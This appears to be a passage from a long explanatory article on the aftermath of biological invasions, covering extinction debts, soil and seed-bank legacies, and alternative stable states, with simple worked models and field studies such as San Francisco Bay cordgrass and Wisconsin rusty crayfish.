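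This is a forecast, and nobody has observed the extinctions. It assumes that the grasses stay and that competition, seed production and dispersal continue much as measured. That is a strong assumption because Californian grassland is so changeable. *Long term data reveal complex dynamics in grassland* followed plots on serpentine soil in northern California from 1983 to 2002, which included two major El Niño events and a long dry spell, and found that rainfall drove most of the changes among the dominant plants. Several good years for the natives could delay extinction, and several bad years could wipe out small populations sooner than average rates suggest. The finding that the invasion has reduced the natives' chances of survival is more certain than the estimate of a few hundred years.

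### How long debts take to fall due

Studies of habitat loss provide broader evidence of how long delayed extinctions take. When people clear a forest and leave isolated fragments, each fragment at first holds more species than it can support, and the surplus disappears over time. Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, found more than a hundred studies of such losses and used the 43 that had enough information. From these they took 385 observations of mammals, birds, reptiles, invertebrates and plants. For each observation, they estimated a half-life, the time in which half the surplus species disappear.

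Half-lives were longer in larger fragments for every group. The best guide was the average number of individuals per species before the habitat loss, n₀:

n₀ = ρA/S₀

where ρ is the number of individuals of all species per unit of area, A is the area of the fragment and S₀ is the original number of species. Except among invertebrates, for which the data were weakest, the half-life rose roughly with the square root of n₀. Four times as many individuals per species therefore meant about twice as long a half-life.

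The first extinction comes long before the half-life has passed. For birds in a fragment of 10 square kilometres, Halley and colleagues estimated a half-life of 351 years but expected the first species to disappear in under ten. Even in 1,000 square kilometres, they expected the first loss within 32 years. Their data fitted a curve on which extinctions are fast at first and then slow greatly, so some species survive for centuries before dying out.

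If invasions follow a similar course, a boom of ten or twenty years could complete some extinctions, but most of the doomed species would still be alive at the bust, leaving many to save. The comparison is loose, though, because Halley and colleagues' model treats habitat loss as sudden, complete and permanent. An invader spreads gradually and often leaves natives alive at low density, and natives may regain the habitat after a bust. Only three of the usable studies concerned plants. Where studies lacked a count of the original species, as many did, the researchers assumed that each fragment had once held every species now found in any fragment. If that was untrue, they would have counted extinctions that never happened.

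Figueiredo's review found an even wider range of estimates, with extinction debts of 9% to 90% of the species currently present. These debts had already lasted between 5 and 570 years, and some projections allowed 1,000 years for all the expected extinctions to occur.

### Six thresholds on the way to extinction

"Extinct" and "not extinct" are crude categories for a process this slow. Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, divide a plant's decline into six thresholds:

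1. Deaths exceed births and arrivals, so a population shrinks.
2. No living plants remain in one or more populations, but seeds or dormant parts survive in the soil.
3. One or more populations have gone completely, including their seeds, while others survive elsewhere.
4. No living plants remain anywhere in the wild, but some soils still hold seeds.
5. The species has gone from the wild and survives only in cultivation or in seed stores.
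6. Nothing is left.

Until a plant species crosses the fifth threshold, a bust can help it without human intervention, because living plants or seeds remain in the wild. After that, the species cannot return unless people replant it. Even before then, a bust may help less than expected. If Guam's snakes vanished tomorrow, for example, the island's trees would still lack the birds that used to carry their seeds.

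Downey and Richardson found abundant evidence that invasive plants push native plants past the first two thresholds, and some evidence that they push them past the third. At one site in New Zealand, 24% of the native plant species could no longer be found after 26 years of invasion by the climber *Clematis vitalba*. The losses included 37% of the herbaceous species but no tall trees, which may only mean that tall trees take longer to die.

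Some declines reversed when people controlled the invader. On Mauritius, two native plants that nobody had recorded for more than 50 years reappeared after weeding. On Tahiti, the number of native species rose at every site where managers had controlled the invasive tree *Miconia calvescens*. These were deliberate removals rather than natural collapses, but they show that a native species can sometimes recover from very low numbers once an invader is gone.

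### The dispute over plant extinctions

Critics of the debt argument point out that invasive plants have caused few known extinctions. In *Species invasions and extinction*, Sax and Gaines (2008) note that introduced predators have wiped out many island animals, while competition from introduced plants has wiped out few island plants. Oceanic islands now have about one naturalized plant species for every native one, so their floras have roughly doubled with little loss. California is also heavily invaded but has lost few plant species. Rejmánek (2018) counted 13 extinct worldwide and another 15 that had disappeared from the state but survived elsewhere, from all causes.

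*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that invasive species are a listed cause in 39 of 153 plant extinctions worldwide, but that figure covers every kind of invader, including animals that eat plants. Downey and Richardson found only five extinct species on the international Red List of threatened species with introduced plants among the listed causes, and no conclusive case in which such plants were the sole cause.

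Theory gives a reason to expect few extinctions. Competing species can coexist if each does best under different conditions, for example if one grows fast while another tolerates drought. If invaders face the same trade-offs as natives, no invader can be better at everything. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* notes that the fossil record fits this idea, since mass arrivals of new species in prehistory caused few if any extinctions through competition. But it also explains that an introduced species that escapes the trade-offs could displace natives entirely.

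Downey and Richardson reply that plants die out too slowly for the low count of extinctions to be reassuring. A predator can hunt down the last members of a species, while an invasive plant usually slows other plants' growth and reduces their seed production. Some seeds may remain alive in the soil for more than 400 years, which makes it hard to declare a plant extinct. Almost no long-term study of an invasion has lasted more than 50 years. Weed control may also have prevented some extinctions that invasive plants would otherwise have caused.

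An invader can eliminate a native species only if it affects that species' whole range. This helps explain the low count of extinctions so far, but it also weakens the case for a large extinction debt, because many widespread natives will always have populations beyond the invader's reach. Species with small ranges are in the most danger.

Downey and Richardson's figures for current declines give the reply some support. Of 196 Red List plants for which assessors had named a particular invasive plant as a threat, 78 were declining and only 6 were increasing; most of the rest had no known trend. But most of the plants also faced other threats, so the invader may not be the main cause. *Interspecific competition with the American Xanthium orientale L. as a possible cause* similarly warns that much of the evidence against invaders is a simple correlation between their abundance and the decline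 of natives in already degraded places.

Extinctions can lag behind an invasion, so many more may follow even if there have been few so far. But more extinctions are not certain, because there would also be few today if natives could persist in refuges indefinitely.

### Telling a debt from lasting coexistence

The most direct test is to track many refuges over a long period and count how often natives disappear from them and how often they return. In the worked example, a landscape of 100 patches would have about six local extinctions and two recolonizations in the first ten years, too few to estimate either rate well. A decline over those years would not show that the native will die out, because a native that will eventually level off at a lower occupancy also declines at first. Researchers need estimates of c and e to tell which outcome to expect.

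Experiments can help with those estimates. If natives flourish when researchers sow them in empty refuges, the refuges are habitable but the plants are failing to reach them, which would suggest a broken network and a possible extinction debt. The University of Toronto's *Invading species can extinguish native plants* quotes Gilbert's proposal to create new habitats as "bridges" between refuges, on ground too poor for the invaders. If empty refuges near the bridges then filled faster than those without bridges, that would be strong evidence that isolation had kept the natives out.

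Low seed production can be an early warning of extinction. Downey and Richardson cite a study of three perennial herbs growing among the invasive shrub *Lonicera maackii* in the United States. The adults survived as well as those growing elsewhere but produced fewer seeds. Whether this leads to extinction depends on how many seeds the population needs to replace itself. Counting the young plants that reach maturity would therefore be a useful next step.

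Old maps offer a quicker way to test for delayed extinctions. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* compared 147 remnants of European grassland with their past and present surroundings. The number of long-lived specialist plant species matched the past landscape better than the present one, which suggests that the plants were still responding to the loss of habitat. Short-lived butterflies showed no such lag over about 40 years. A similar test for an invasion could check whether the number of native species in today's refuges fits the refuges' size and spacing before the invader came better than their present size and spacing.

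Researchers can also compare predicted extinctions with actual ones. *Extinction debts and colonization credits of non-forest plants in the European Alps* did this for 135 plant species and found that 66% still occupied some plots where models predicted they would have disappeared. For those species, an average of 16% of the predicted local extinctions had not happened. That shortfall could be partly extinction debt and partly model error. Resurveying the plots decades later would help separate the two, because a real debt should shrink as the missing extinctions occur.

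## Altered soils and seed banks

Invasive plants can leave native plants without the seed or suitable soil they need to recover. Some invaders add nitrogen to the soil or change its acidity, and some release chemicals that suppress their neighbours. Others alter the fungi and bacteria around the roots, or fill the ground with their own seed while the native seed runs out. These changes fade at different speeds once the invader declines, and some may not fade at all unless people intervene.

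### How a soil change builds up and drains away

A simple model treats the change as a stock that the invader adds to and that natural processes drain:

dL/dt = aN − rL

- L is the altered soil stock, such as the extra nitrogen in each square metre of ground.
- N is the invader's abundance.
- a is the input rate, or how much each unit of invader adds in a year.
- r is the yearly loss rate, or the fraction of the stock that washes out, decays or goes into other plants.

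If the invader's abundance, N, stays constant, the stock grows quickly at first and then levels off at aN/r, where losses equal additions. After T years it reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−rT) of that maximum. If the invader then vanishes, the stock halves every 0.693/r years.

The table is an illustration with an assumed loss rate of r = 0.05, which gives a half-life of about 14 years.

| Length of invasion | Stock when the invader vanishes, as a share of the maximum | Years to fall to 10% of the maximum |
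|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 22% | 16 |
| 10 years | 39% | 27 |
| 20 years | 63% | 37 |
| 40 years | 86% | 43 |

A longer invasion leaves a longer-lasting legacy, but only up to a point. Even after centuries of invasion, the stock would take about 46 years to fall to 10% of its maximum. The loss rate, r, matters much more than the length of the invasion. If r were 0.5, the stock would reach that level less than five years after the end of either a 5-year or a 40-year invasion.

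A partial collapse may never clear the soil. If the invader falls to a tenth of its former abundance and stays there, a large stock in the soil declines towards 10% of its maximum without quite reaching it.

In the model, a stock with a loss rate of 0.05 per year shrinks by only 14% in three years, a decline that a short field study could easily miss.

Recovery after the removal of Japanese stiltgrass in Virginia only partly fits the model, because it stopped after the first year, whereas a single stock would have kept shrinking. Tekiela and Barney found that calcium, magnesium, manganese, boron and light in the weeded plots had moved away from invaded levels, but acidity, potassium, zinc, copper and soil moisture had not. The soil may hold several stocks, some of which drain within months and others over decades.

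Tekiela and Barney also sowed stiltgrass in uninvaded forest. After three years, most soil measures still resembled those of uninvaded ground, as expected early in an invasion. But the grass was also sparse, covering only about 1% of the sown plots in the first two years and 20% in the third. In the Weed Science Society of America's *Research Shows the Impact of Invasive Plants Can Linger Long After Eradication* (2017), Tekiela concludes that new invasions leave weaker legacies than old ones, so early eradication is important.

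### Nitrogen and acidity

Many of the best-documented soil legacies come from plants that fix nitrogen. Bacteria in their roots turn nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use, and fallen leaves add it to the soil. Native plants adapted to poor soil tend to gain less from the extra nitrogen than fast-growing weeds do. The surplus fades as rain washes it down, plants take it up and microbes return it to the air.

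Altered soils can take a long time to recover. Von Holle and colleagues (2013) compared coastal pine-oak forest with stands of black locust, a nitrogen-fixing tree, and with former black locust stands. At least 14 years after the trees were removed, the former stands still had more available nitrogen and more non-native plant cover than the pine-oak forest.

*Acacia saligna*, an Australian tree, has invaded South Africa's fynbos, a shrubland on acidic, nutrient-poor soil. Clearing the tree made one form of nitrogen more plentiful in the soil. Nsikani, Novoa and colleagues (2017), in *Acacia saligna's soil legacy effects persist up to 10 years after clearing*, studied three sites in the Western Cape. Each had an uninvaded area, one that acacias had occupied for more than 20 years, and one cleared 2, 6 or 10 years earlier. The researchers sampled the top 10 centimetres of soil at five points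 in each area.

Cleared ground had 2.16 to 4.35 milligrams more nitrate per kilogram of soil than uninvaded ground, and 1.55 to 6.67 milligrams more than soil under living acacias. The simple model cannot produce the increase over living acacias, because its stock should start to shrink as soon as the invader is gone. Nsikani and colleagues suggest that sunlight warmed the newly exposed soil and stimulated the microbes that make nitrate. They also suspect that weeds and acacias cut in later rounds of clearing released more nitrogen as they rotted. Dead plants would then be a second stock that adds nitrogen to the soil. A natural die-off would leave the dead trees in place, so a similar rise in nitrate could follow.

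The study cannot show how fast the nitrate fades, because it had only one site for each clearing age and yearly rainfall ranged from 361 millimetres at one site to 1,018 at another. Soil pH, for example, did not recover steadily with time since clearing. Acacias had raised it by 0.6 to 1.8 units, making the soil roughly 4 to 60 times less acidic. At the sites cleared 2 and 6 years earlier, pH was between the invaded and uninvaded levels, but at the site cleared 10 years earlier it was still as high as under the acacias.

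Rain should eventually wash the excess nitrate out of sandy soil, but it carries the nitrate into the groundwater. Jovanovic, Israel and colleagues (2009), in *Nitrogen dynamics in land cleared of alien vegetation (Acacia saligna)*, expect concentrations in the groundwater beneath cleared land to stay high until all the excess has washed out of the soil above.

Decaying acacia leaves probably caused the rise in pH. Invasive pines have the opposite effect, because their needles rot slowly and contain little calcium. *Belowground legacies of Pinus contorta invasion and removal result in multiple mechanisms* (Dickie, St John and colleagues, 2014) reports that pines make the soil more acidic and build up organic matter near the surface. A pH change in either direction can affect native plants, because acidity influences which microbes live in the soil and how much manganese, zinc and some other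 nutrients plants can obtain.

Altered soil chemistry does not always harm native plants. Nsikani (2018) reported that soil chemistry altered by acacias did not reduce the growth of the sugarbush, a native shrub. Nsikani and colleagues had already advised managers to focus on removing acacia seedlings and other weeds rather than restoring the soil, partly because there are few ways to restore it and none is sure to work.

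Clearing an invasive plant can also leave soil poorer than before. In *Removal of invasive Scotch broom increases its negative effects on soil chemistry*, Slesak, Harrington and colleagues (2022) compared three kinds of plot at two Douglas-fir plantations, one in Washington and one in Oregon. Scotch broom, a nitrogen-fixing shrub, had never invaded the first kind, was left growing in the second, and was cut and carried away from the third. Each site had ten plots of each kind.

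Over four years, total nitrogen did not differ between the invaded, cleared and uninvaded plots. At the Washington site, where the soil was already poorer, the cleared plots had about 40% less potassium and 25% less phosphorus than the uninvaded ones, as well as less calcium and magnesium. Differences in Oregon were smaller and mostly not significant. At both sites, native plants covered less ground where the team had removed the broom than where it still grew. Carrying the shrubs away may have contributed to the nutrient loss, since the nutrients in their stems and leaves never returned to the soil. If so, a natural collapse would deplete the soil less.

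### Chemicals that suppress other plants

Some plants release chemicals that kill neighbouring plants or slow their growth, a process called allelopathy. Once the invader and its remains have gone, the chemicals left in the soil break down or wash away, but for many invaders nobody knows how long this takes.

*Soil impacts after Scotch broom removal* (Grove 2019) describes the planting of about 10,000 Douglas-fir seedlings on land cleared of Scotch broom. Ninety percent died, although there was no broom left to compete with them. Grove considered added nitrogen and sparteine as possible causes. Sparteine is a toxin that protects broom's leaves and stems from disease and from animals that eat them. At the time, researchers knew almost nothing about how it builds up in soil or how long it lasts there. The deaths alone do not show that sparteine was responsible, since drought can also kill seedlings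 on open ground. A better test would measure sparteine in the soil after clearing, then add the same amount to clean soil and see whether seedlings die.

Garlic mustard, a herb from Europe and Asia that has invaded North American forests, harms other plants less directly. It produces chemicals called glucosinolates. In *Plant invasion (garlic mustard; Alliaria petiolata) alters fungal community composition*, Anthony, Frey and colleagues (2015) report that these chemicals reduce plant diversity by keeping mycorrhizal fungi from colonizing roots. These fungi supply plants with water and nutrients in exchange for sugar. Garlic mustard grows without them, so their decline does not harm it. *Negative effects of an allelopathic invader on AM fungal plant species* attributes changes in the wider plant community to harm to species that depend on one type of these fungi. The damage could outlast the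 chemicals, because those species remain at a disadvantage until the fungi return.

The evidence is less clear for *Rhododendron ponticum*, an evergreen shrub that has invaded British woods and heaths. *Shrub establishment favoured and grass dominance reduced in acid heath grassland systems* (Jones, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research on whether its toxins hinder recovery as inconclusive. On cleared heath in Snowdonia, Wales, the researchers found that shrubs established more readily and grasses were less dominant. They had expected rhododendron to leave soil that suited shrubs of the heather family, so lasting changes to the soil may favour some native plants over others.

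### Fungi and bacteria

Anthony, Stinson and colleagues (2019), in *Fungal communities do not recover after removing invasive Alliaria petiolata (garlic mustard)*, tested whether soil fungi return after people remove the invader. They marked out 72 plots, each three metres square, in eight forests in southern New England. A third were uninvaded, a third were invaded, and in the rest the team pulled up all the garlic mustard every year. They identified the soil fungi from their DNA one and three years after the weeding began.

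The fungi recovered by some measures but not others. Invaded soil had more kinds of fungi than uninvaded soil, and by the third year the number in the weeded plots had returned to the uninvaded level. The weeded plots shared 217 kinds with the invaded plots that year, down from 484 in the first year, but the number they shared with uninvaded plots hardly changed, going from 246 to 240. Their overall mix of species was still statistically indistinguishable from that in invaded soil. Comparisons between the years are rough because the later analysis used about a quarter as many DNA sequences per sample.

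The legacy was also small compared with the natural differences between forests. Whether a plot was uninvaded, invaded or weeded accounted for only 2–3% of the variation in its fungi, while the forest it was in accounted for 14–19%. Nobody had sampled the plots before garlic mustard arrived, so some of the differences between them may be older than the invasion.

The same study provides rare evidence of what happens when an invader declines on its own. Between the two samplings, garlic mustard in the untouched plots fell from 14 adult plants per square metre to 6. In the first sampling, those plots had a smaller share of mycorrhizal fungi than uninvaded ground, and larger shares of decomposers and of fungi that can cause disease. By the third year, these differences had disappeared. Anthony and colleagues suggest that the decline in adult plants allowed the fungi to recover. The first sampling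 took place in a drought year, so the weather may also have contributed to the change.

The stock model describes living communities poorly. A chemical surplus can decline steadily, but a missing fungus returns only if its spores arrive and can grow, and a few survivors can rebuild a large population. Unwanted fungi can also lie dormant. *Olpidium brassicae*, a fungus that can transmit plant viruses, has spores that can survive for up to 20 years. It occurred in invaded and weeded plots but never in uninvaded ones.

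Soil microbes may also not recover until the soil's chemistry does. In *Legacy effects of an invasive legume more strongly impact bacterial than plant communities*, Yannelli, Keet and colleagues (2025) compared cleared, invaded and uninvaded ground in three South African conservation areas with *Acacia saligna*. The bacteria in cleared soil still resembled those in invaded soil, which the researchers linked to the change in pH. Carbon and potassium were returning to uninvaded levels, but nitrate and available phosphorus had improved in only one area. Even so, the native plant community showed signs of recovery, which suggests that at least some native plants can return before the bacteria do.

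### Seed banks

The seed bank is the living seeds in the soil. An invader adds its own seeds to it and crowds out native plants, which then stop adding theirs. The native seeds already in the soil sprout, rot or get eaten without being replaced. After the invader's population collapses, its seeds also dwindle unless some grow into plants that set more seed. The native seed bank can refill only from surviving plants nearby or from seed that people sow.

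An invasive plant can account for much of the seed in the soil. At Scotch broom sites, including ground cleared four years earlier, the soil held enough live seed to produce an estimated 578,500 broom plants per hectare, or about 58 per square metre.

In Scotland's oak woods, the shortage of native seed seems to matter more. *Understorey plant community composition reflects its invasion history decades after invasive Rhododendron* (MacLean, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) reports that even 30 years after managers cleared *Rhododendron ponticum*, the plants of the woodland floor typically did not resemble those of uninvaded woods. Mosses and liverworts had returned within a few years, but grasses and other non-woody flowering plants had barely recovered. Clearing was still worthwhile, because cleared sites were far richer in species than invaded ones (James Hutton Institute, *Native plants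 need re-seeding after rhododendron removal*).

*Invasion by Rhododendron ponticum depletes the native seed bank with long-term impacts*, by MacLean, Mitchell and colleagues, describes greenhouse germination trials that tested which seeds remained in soil from 30 Scottish oak woodland sites. According to a summary by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), seed banks at invaded sites had half as many species as those at uninvaded sites. Cleared sites also had fewer species than uninvaded ones, because birch seed had come to dominate.

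The team also tested whether the native plants failed to return because their seed was missing, because a dense layer of moss kept it from reaching the soil, or because rhododendron had left harmful chemicals behind. They concluded that a shortage of seed was responsible, not lasting effects on the soil (MacLean, Mitchell and colleagues, *Seed limitation, not soil legacy effects, prevents native understory from establishing*). This fits the early return of the mosses and liverworts, which spread by tiny windborne spores.

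Seed banks violate two assumptions of the stock model. The model treats the invader's abundance as set from outside, but stored invader seed can produce new invaders, so L can raise N again. The model also assumes that a legacy shrinks by a fixed fraction each year, but a shortage of native seed shrinks only as fast as new seed arrives, which in an isolated wood may be hardly at all. One season of sowing might then achieve more than another 30 years of waiting.

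### Soil effects that faded

Some invaders leave much less behind. One of the studies pooled in *Leaving a trace*, by Le Roux, Leishman and colleagues (2024), found that African olive, an invasive tree in Australia, affected native legumes by altering the soil, but that these effects did not persist.

The reason is uncertain, but African olive, unlike the acacias and broom, does not fix nitrogen and so does not leave a surplus of it in the soil. Native legumes may also be less sensitive than other native plants to a change in soil nitrogen, because many legumes get their own from the air. The choice of measurement could matter too, because Le Roux and colleagues judged the legacy by its effect on native plants, whereas many of the studies that found lasting legacies measured the soil itself. The soil that acacias left behind would also count as harmless if it were judged by its effect on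 the sugarbush.

The absence of nitrogen fixation cannot be the whole explanation, since neither garlic mustard nor stiltgrass fixes nitrogen and both left soil altered for at least three years. Time since removal probably matters too. *Topsoil and Vegetation Dynamics 14 Years after Eucalyptus grandis Removal* examined land in South Africa's Eastern Cape cleared of eucalyptus, another tree that does not fix nitrogen. After 14 years, the topsoil differed significantly from that of natural sites only in phosphorus and magnesium. The paper cites a study that found recovery on land cleared of acacias 15 years earlier but not on land cleared 6 years earlier.

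An invader's effects can also weaken without removal. For *Effects of a non-native grass invasion decline over time*, researchers planted native trees and herbs in field plots, introduced stiltgrass to half the plots and followed them all for eight years. The grass dominated for the first four years, making up more than 60% of the herbaceous growth, but its effects later declined. That invasion was young, so any change in the soil had little time to build up. The stands that Tekiela and Barney weeded in Virginia were of unknown age but already stable and probably older, which may partly explain why so much of the soil there stayed close to its invaded condition.

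## Altered habitats and the feedbacks that keep them altered

Some invaders change the physical shape of a place as well as its soil chemistry. They trap mud, strip away plants or expose the ground to erosion. Ecologists use the term "ecosystem engineers" for species that alter the living space and resources available to other species. A beaver that dams a stream is a familiar native example. *The ghosts of ecosystem engineers* calls the lasting changes these species leave "ecosystem engineering legacy effects".

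An altered habitat may last only because it decays slowly, as dead roots do in wet mud. The old habitat should then return with time. But some altered habitats also maintain themselves. In a muddy lake, for example, plants that would have cleared the water cannot get enough light to grow, so the lake may stay muddy even after the invader has vanished.

### Cordgrass in San Francisco Bay

Cordgrasses (*Spartina*) are tall grasses that grow on tidal shores. In San Francisco Bay, an introduced cordgrass crossed with the native one, and the hybrid turned bare mudflats into dense meadows. As in the Yangtze estuary, the stems trapped sediment and the ground rose. They also shaded the mud, which reduced the microscopic algae that many small animals eat. Below the surface, the roots and creeping stems formed thick mats. Dead plant matter built up, oxygen ran short, and the mud held more sulfide,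 which harms many of the animals living there. Worms that ate decaying matter underground replaced clams, small crustaceans and worms that fed at the surface.

California state agencies began spraying the hybrid with herbicide in 2006. Reynolds, Glanz and colleagues (2017), in *Ghost of invasion past*, studied the Elsie Roemer Bird Sanctuary in Alameda, which the grass had invaded nearly 40 years earlier. Spraying there started in 2008 and had killed almost all the grass by 2011. By 2013, surveyors could find none. From that summer to the following spring, the researchers compared the cleared ground with mudflat 5 to 10 metres away that the grass had never reached.

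More than four years after eradication, according to the paper, the cleared ground still differed from the mudflat. It contained more silt and decaying matter, and the water in the mud had about four times as much sulfide. Nine months into the study, cleared plots that the researchers had left alone had fewer animals and fewer species living in the mud than similar plots on the mudflat. The cleared plots were also up to about 15 centimetres higher, although the two areas had been at the same height before the invasion.

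The dead root mat lost about half its mass during those nine months. Measurements at other sites in the bay suggest that a mat takes six years or more to break down completely, because mud contains so little oxygen. The raised ground may last even longer. Sediment does not rot, so it stays until waves or currents carry it away.

Reynolds and colleagues also tested whether animals from the invaded marsh were still present. They pushed 500 wooden stakes into each of several one-metre-square plots to imitate cordgrass stems. After nine months, the eastern mudsnail, another introduced species, had crowded into the staked plots but was very scarce in the bare ones. When the team pulled out the stakes, the snails began to leave within 48 hours, and a month later only two remained across all the plots.

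The snails had therefore outlasted the grass that once sheltered them and remained on the mud at low density. In their native range they can live up to 70 years, so the adults could persist for decades even if they failed to breed. Reynolds and colleagues warn that the invaded community could quickly reassemble if the hybrid or a similar plant returned. This is a concern for restoration because native cordgrass might provide the same shelter.

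The evidence that the root mat slowed recovery is weaker. On cleared ground, the stakes attracted both worms and crustaceans, but on the mudflat only crustaceans increased significantly. The researchers concluded that the decaying mat still offered worms food and shelter. But the stakes did not significantly increase the number of animals that feed below the surface in either area, and burying extra dead cordgrass did not raise the total number of animals. The mat may well have slowed recovery, since the sulfide and decaying matter were still there, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

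Eradication can still bring benefits while a site is recovering. In *Restoration through eradication?*, Holsman, McDonald and colleagues (2010) found that removing an invasive cordgrass partly restored the habitat for the Dungeness crab, a native predator.

### Grazing and erosion

Introduced mammals can alter a habitat by eating the plants that maintain it. In dry country, plant cover helps the topsoil absorb rain. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) reports that when this cover disappears, more rain runs off, and the water that does soak in soon sinks beyond the reach of most roots. Wind and running water carry away the fertile topsoil. Seedlings then cannot take root on ground where mature plants would have survived, so removing the grazers may not be enough to bring the plants back.

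Livestock can turn a savannah from open grass into dense thicket. Heavy grazing removes the grass that fuels natural fires. Without fires, shrubs establish in wet years and suppress the remaining grass, which makes fires even less likely. The thicket persists until the trees begin to die and enough grass grows to carry a fire again. How long recovery takes therefore depends on how long the trees live as well as on how soon the grazing stops.

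Introduced grasses can also spread after people remove non-native grazers. In research that Reynolds and colleagues cite, the grasses changed light and soil conditions and slowed the return of native shrubs.

Some places recover well once an introduced mammal has gone. In the Falklands, islands with invasive rats have fewer species of perching birds than islands without them. *The ghost of invasives past* (2016) reports that islands cleared of rats had as many species as islands that rats had never reached, although the mix of species may still differ. This recovery shows little about erosion, because birds can fly in from another island but lost topsoil has to form again.

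### How an ecosystem can have two stable states

The thicket and the open savannah may be alternative stable states, which are different lasting conditions that an ecosystem can hold under the same outside pressures, depending on its history. Beisner (2003) explains that a community in such a system returns to its old state after a small disturbance but may move to another after a large one. Beisner lists invasions by exotic species among past examples.

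Two states can exist because of positive feedback, in which a change promotes more of the same change. Shallow lakes are one of the best-studied cases. Underwater plants keep the water clear by taking up nutrients, holding the mud in place and sheltering the water fleas that eat algae. Clear water lets in the light the plants need. If enough nutrients wash in from farms and towns, algae cloud the water and the plants die. Fish then eat the exposed water fleas and stir up mud as they search for food, which keeps the water cloudy.

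Reducing a lake's nutrients to the level at which its plants died is often not enough to bring the plants back. According to Scheffer and colleagues, the water clears only at substantially lower levels, a pattern known as hysteresis. Whole-lake experiments have shown that temporarily removing most of the fish, a form of "shock therapy", can return a lake to a lasting clear state if its nutrient level is not too high.

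Invasive fish and crustaceans can also push a shallow lake past a tipping point into a degraded state that is difficult to reverse. The University of Cambridge reports research in which invaders such as silver carp and the American signal crayfish reduced populations of other important organisms and degraded the water.

A temporary change can have lasting effects in an ecosystem of this kind. From the 1890s, elephant hunting and rinderpest, a cattle disease, left parts of Botswana and Tanzania with few large plant-eaters for several decades. Tree seedlings that animals would normally have eaten grew into woodland. Grazing animals could not destroy the mature trees, so the woodland persisted until people and high densities of elephants began to clear it.

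Several pressures combined to switch Caribbean reefs from coral to algae. Fishing had removed most of the fish that eat algae, leaving the reefs dependent on sea urchins for grazing, and extra nutrients probably helped the algae grow. The urchins still kept the algae in check, even after a hurricane damaged the coral in 1981. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, and algae quickly overgrew the reefs. The disease might have done far less harm if the reefs had still been full of fish. Scheffer and colleagues expect the change to be hard to reverse, because grazing animals find mature algae less palatable and the algae stop young corals from settling.

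### A worked example

A short equation reproduces this behaviour. It is a version of a general model by Scheffer and colleagues, with most of the constants set to 1:

dx/dt = a − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

- x is the degree of degradation. On eroding land it could be the amount of bare soil.
- a is the total outside pressure, here the background pressure plus the pressure from the invader.
- −x is natural recovery, such as plants recolonizing bare ground. It speeds up as the damage increases.
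- x⁸/(1 + x⁸) is the feedback, or damage that causes further damage, such as erosion of soil that is already bare.

The feedback is almost absent in a healthy ecosystem. It adds only 0.004 to the rate of degradation at x = 0.5, but 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.96 at x = 1.5.

The ecosystem stops changing when recovery balances the pressure and the feedback, which means that:

a = x − x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

As x rises from zero, the right-hand side climbs to 0.660 at x = 0.77, falls to 0.389 at x = 1.20 and then climbs again. A healthy ecosystem therefore becomes degraded once a exceeds about 0.66, and a degraded one recovers only once a falls below about 0.39. Between those values, either state can last.

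Suppose the background pressure is 0.20 and the invader adds 0.50 at its peak. The table gives the level at which degradation settles at each stage.

| Stage | Total pressure (a) | Degradation (x) | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 0.20 | 0.20 | healthy |
| Invader at its peak | 0.70 | 1.68 | degraded |
| Invader falls to half its peak | 0.45 | 1.38 | still degraded |
| Invader falls to a fifth of its peak | 0.30 | 0.30 | healthy |

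Halving the invader reduces degradation by less than a fifth, although an ecosystem that had never tipped would be healthy under the same total pressure of 0.45. The invader had to add 0.46 to the pressure to tip the ecosystem, but its contribution must fall below 0.19, about 38% of its peak, before the ecosystem recovers.

Now suppose the background pressure is 0.45, perhaps because of farm runoff. Before the invasion the ecosystem still looks healthy, with degradation x at 0.45. But the invader now needs to add only 0.21 to tip it. Even if the invader then disappears completely, the remaining pressure is too high for recovery, and x settles at 1.38. To restore the ecosystem, managers could reduce the background pressure below 0.39 or repair the damage directly, for example by replanting. If they brought x below about 1.05, undoing roughly a quarter of the damage, the ecosystem would recover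 the rest of the way by itself.

Under the same equation, direct repair can fail if it comes too early. The healthy state does not exist while the invader is at its peak and total pressure is 0.70, so a site replanted then would degrade again.

These thresholds depend on how abruptly the feedback takes hold. Two stable states are possible only if the feedback, at its steepest, grows faster than recovery as x rises. It grows about twice as fast with an exponent of 8, but at most about two-thirds as fast with an exponent of 2. In the second case, each level of pressure leads to a single outcome, and the damage reverses smoothly as the invader declines. Real ecosystems differ in the same way. Scheffer and colleagues note that shallow lakes can show pronounced hysteresis in their response to nutrients, while deeper lakes may respond smoothly.

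### Rusty crayfish and sunfish

The rusty crayfish invasion of northern Wisconsin is one of the best tests of this theory. In *Are rapid transitions between invasive and native species*, Hansen, Ives and colleagues (2013) used 31 years of records from two lakes where the invasion went in opposite directions. In Trout Lake, crayfish spread slowly around the shore for more than two decades, then became dominant while native sunfish declined. In the much smaller Sparkling Lake, crayfish were already established when the records began in 1981. From 2001 to 2008, researchers trapped the adults, and changes to the fishing rules increased predation on the young. Crayfish fell to about a hundredth of their former abundance, and sunfish became dominant.

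Crayfish eat sunfish eggs and destroy the water plants in which young sunfish live, and sunfish eat young crayfish. Whichever species is abundant in a lake therefore keeps the other scarce, which protects its own young.

A drought lowered Sparkling Lake from 2005 to 2009, exposing most of the stones near the shore where young crayfish hide from predators. Crayfish were still scarce in 2011, three years after the trapping ended. The feedback with sunfish could explain that, but so could the loss of hiding places.

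Hansen and colleagues fitted a population model to the catches from both lakes to separate these effects. The model explained 91% of the variation in crayfish but only 31% of the variation in sunfish, whose catches were very erratic. The outcome depended mainly on how many young crayfish each adult produced. If this rate stayed above about 29% of its estimated maximum, crayfish always drove out the sunfish. If it fell below about 13%, sunfish always drove out the crayfish. Between these thresholds, whichever species was already established could keep the other out, as the theory of alternative stable states predicts.

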